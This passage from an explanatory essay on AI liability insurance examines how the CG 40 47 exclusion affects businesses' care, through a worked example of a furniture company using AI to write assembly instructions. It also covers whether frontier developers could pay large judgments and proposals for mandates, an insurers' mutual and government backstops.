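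AI would be harder for insurers to assess in some ways. Hinton reported that standard cyber controls would not have fully prevented any of the AI incidents Erin Kenneally reviewed, so insurers can't simply reuse their cyber checklists. They also have few claims from which to learn what works instead, because businesses that use AI barely appear in the loss data so far (Sellers, 2026, *Deepfakes and copyright suits are writing AI's first loss history*). Insurers could still manage a narrow, frequent risk. Schwarcz and Wolff think insurers may be able to predict crashes of self-driving cars, which are common enough to count and hard to hide.

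### How an exclusion affects care

An insurer that excludes AI losses doesn't pay for them, so it has no reason to inspect a business's chatbot or offer a discount for checking the chatbot's answers. The business has more reason to be careful, because it now has to pay for those losses itself. Which effect matters more depends on what the insurer did about AI risk before the exclusion and how much the business has to lose.

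Suppose a furniture company uses generative AI to write assembly instructions. Each year there is a 2% chance that an error will injure a customer and lead to a $1 million judgment. An engineer's review would cost $6,000 a year and reduce the chance to 1%. The review is worth paying for, since it prevents an average of $10,000 of harm a year. The table shows whether the company would pay for it, ignoring legal fees and damage to its reputation.

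| The company's position | What the review saves it each year | Does it pay for the review? | What the injured customer can recover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covered, with the same premium whatever it does | Nothing | No | $1 million |
| Covered, with a premium based on its risk | $10,000 | Yes | $1 million |
| AI excluded, and the company has $5 million in assets | $10,000 | Yes | $1 million |
| AI excluded, and the company has $400,000 in assets | $4,000 | No | Up to $400,000 |

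Most CGL policies today probably resemble the top row, since insurers have not been pricing AI risk. If so, an exclusion would lead to safer instructions at a company with $5 million, and an injured customer could still recover in full. This is the best argument that exclusions can reduce harm, and it holds even if the insurer knows nothing about AI.

The argument can fail for a company like the smaller one, which can't lose more than $400,000. Halving the chance of a judgment saves it only 1% of that sum. In this example, any company with less than $600,000 in assets would skip the review. Lawyers call such a company "judgment-proof" because it can't pay what a court might order. The exclusion leaves the smaller company's instructions as dangerous as before and costs an injured customer at least $600,000. The asset cutoff is not exact, because a small owner who fears losing the business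 might still pay for the review.

An exclusion therefore makes a business more careful only if:

- the owner knows about the exclusion;
- no other policy covers the loss;
- the business has enough assets to pay a large part of a judgment;
- it can do something about the risk;
- the insurer was not already rewarding the same precautions.

Many small businesses may not meet the first condition. An owner who never noticed the exclusion will be no more careful than before, but will have no coverage if a customer sues. The fourth condition also matters, because the furniture company can have an engineer read its instructions but can't correct the AI model that wrote them.

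An exclusion gives companies a financial reason to avoid AI, which reduces harm if AI is the more dangerous option but can increase it if AI is safer. Suppose a human writer would make enough mistakes to raise the annual chance of a judgment to 3%, and the CGL policy covers the writer's errors but excludes the AI's. With AI and the engineer's review, the company with $5 million would face $10,000 a year in expected uninsured losses and pay $6,000 for the review. Unless AI saved it more than $16,000 a year in other costs, the company would do better financially with the human writer. Its customers would then be three times as likely to be injured as they would be with reviewed AI instructions.

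CSIS goes further and warns that businesses may treat an AI activity they can't insure as "effectively prohibited". The comparison with oil tankers is weak here because a tanker without insurance can't enter most oil ports, while a contractor whose commercial general liability policy includes the CG 40 47 exclusion is still insured and can usually show a client a valid certificate. The contractor can keep using AI unless the client checks for the exclusion. Exclusions would come closer to a ban if clients began refusing them in contracts.

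Excluding AI also deprives insurers of information. An insurer that covers injuries caused by AI investigates the claims and can learn which precautions failed. If most insurers exclude AI, they will collect fewer of the records they say they need to price the coverage.

### Insurance for the companies that develop AI models

CG 40 47 matters mainly to businesses that use AI. The companies that develop the most capable models face much larger claims and buy insurance through specialist brokers. An exclusion on a furniture company's policy doesn't reduce OpenAI's coverage or give OpenAI much reason to change its models.

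OpenAI reportedly has $300 million in coverage, but one person told the Financial Times in October 2025 that the true figure was significantly lower, according to Insurance Journal. Semafor's *Insurers grapple with covering AI claims* (2025) noted that investors had given the company $60 billion, which is about 200 times the $300 million figure.

In October 2026, Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public. It disclosed that its insurance did not fully pay for its $1.5 billion copyright settlement, that its directors and officers (D&O) insurance costs are rising, and that it has promised some indemnities with no upper limit, according to Sellers (2026) in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*. Anthropic also warned in the filing that a catastrophe could cause losses beyond insurers' "capacity or expertise", EconoTimes reported in *Anthropic IPO Filing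 Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026).

Some of the most serious losses may not be insured. Trout considers it almost certain that developers' existing policies exclude warlike acts, nuclear harm and failures of critical infrastructure. A developer could therefore be insured if a faulty answer injures one person but not if its model helps attackers shut down a power grid.

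#### Could developers pay a very large judgment?

Trout, who works at AIUC but says the company did not fund the research, asks whether frontier developers could pay $20 billion, roughly the most that commercial insurers could cover for one company. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon clearly could pay that much. When Trout wrote, a judgment of that size looked likely to bankrupt startups such as Mistral and Cohere. Anthropic was a possible exception because it might raise more money.

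Anthropic's financial position has since changed. It had $131 billion on hand, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), so a $20 billion judgment would take about 15% of its money. It had also committed to buy about $800 billion of computing power, and if the company failed, an injured person would compete with those suppliers for payment. Even so, Anthropic could probably pay the judgment without insurance. Smaller developers could not, and a large enough disaster could bankrupt any developer.

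An essay in Noema argues that ordinary liability can't control risks too large to insure, because a developer that expects a disaster to bankrupt it has little financial reason to prevent an even worse one. The essay proposes that courts use punitive damages, which exceed the victim's actual loss.

Trout gives other reasons why developers might take too little care. They are racing for customers, and safety research by one company also benefits its competitors. Founders may also be overconfident. Trout expects insurers to do the most good where these pressures combine with rare, catastrophic risks, and much less good with small accidents, which customers and lawsuits already give companies reasons to avoid. By this reasoning, most of the injuries that CG 40 47 excludes are not the kind that regulation by insurers would do the most to prevent.

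### Compulsory insurance and government backstops

No state or federal law appears to require frontier developers, or businesses that use AI in general, to carry AI insurance. California's governor vetoed SB 1047, a 2024 bill that would have made some developers liable for harm. In 2025 he signed SB 53, which instead requires large developers to report risks and safeguards. According to Schwarcz and Wolff, SB 53 limits penalties to $1 million even for major incidents, including those that kill more than 50 people.

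States have mandated liability insurance before. Massachusetts required it for drivers in 1927, and every other state except New Hampshire eventually followed. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio has called on governments to require AI companies to carry liability insurance, as nuclear operators must. CSIS objects that the nuclear system covers only about a hundred US reactors, all supervised by one federal agency. This is a good reason not to copy that system for every business that uses AI, but there are even fewer frontier developers than reactors.

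Trout proposes a mandate limited to a few major developers and to catastrophic risks. Developers could not meet it with a captive insurer that covers only its owner, because that would not be an independent check. Trout considers a broad requirement to buy ordinary AI insurance worse, because insurers could satisfy it by selling cheap policies that cover routine claims and asking buyers few questions.

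Trout would prefer the developers to insure one another through a mutual, an insurer that its policyholders own. Dattani develops the idea in *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (2026), written with Trout and their AIUC colleague Rune Kvist. The mutual would enforce safety standards, review members' incidents and pool their research. If one member's model caused a disaster, the others would help pay, so each would have a reason to object to a rival's careless release. But the members would also be competitors setting their own rules, and might agree on standards that are easy to meet.

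Opponents of this approach think the government should set standards directly. Schwarcz and Wolff favor rules that require companies to test their systems and report harm, though they admit regulators will also struggle to identify the best safeguards. Expanding liability to make insurance work also has costs. The legal scholar Mark Geistfeld, whose abstract LexBlog reproduced, argues that strict liability would often pay for injuries that victims' health insurance already covers. Businesses would pass the cost of that duplicate coverage on to customers.

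A mandate also works only if insurers can pay claims, so some proposals include a government backstop for losses above what private insurers can cover. In the United States, the Price-Anderson Act of 1957 provides a backstop for nuclear accidents, and the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of 2002 does so for terrorist attacks. Britain set up Pool Re, a shared reinsurer, in 1993 after bombings in London led reinsurers to stop covering terrorism.

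CSIS recommends that Congress prepare a similar program for AI but introduce it in stages, starting with a national database of AI incidents at NIST, because insurers need loss data to set prices. Under the plan, licensed independent organizations would also check companies' AI, and the NAIC would convene a federal and state working group on exclusions.

A backstop could create moral hazard, because developers and insurers have less reason to prevent the worst disasters if they expect taxpayers to pay for them. The government could charge developers a premium based on their risk, as Trout has suggested elsewhere, or set safety conditions for coverage. Cyber insurers have asked for a federal backstop at various times, but it was never clear which losses the government would cover or what it would require of insurers.

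Expected regulation already influences the market for AI insurance. *E/Insuring the AI Age* (Lior, 2025) reports interviews with underwriters, brokers and businesses that use AI, who closely linked the growth of AI insurance to new rules and large fines. If they are right, weaker government regulation would reduce demand for AI coverage and leave insurers with fewer customers on whom to impose conditions.
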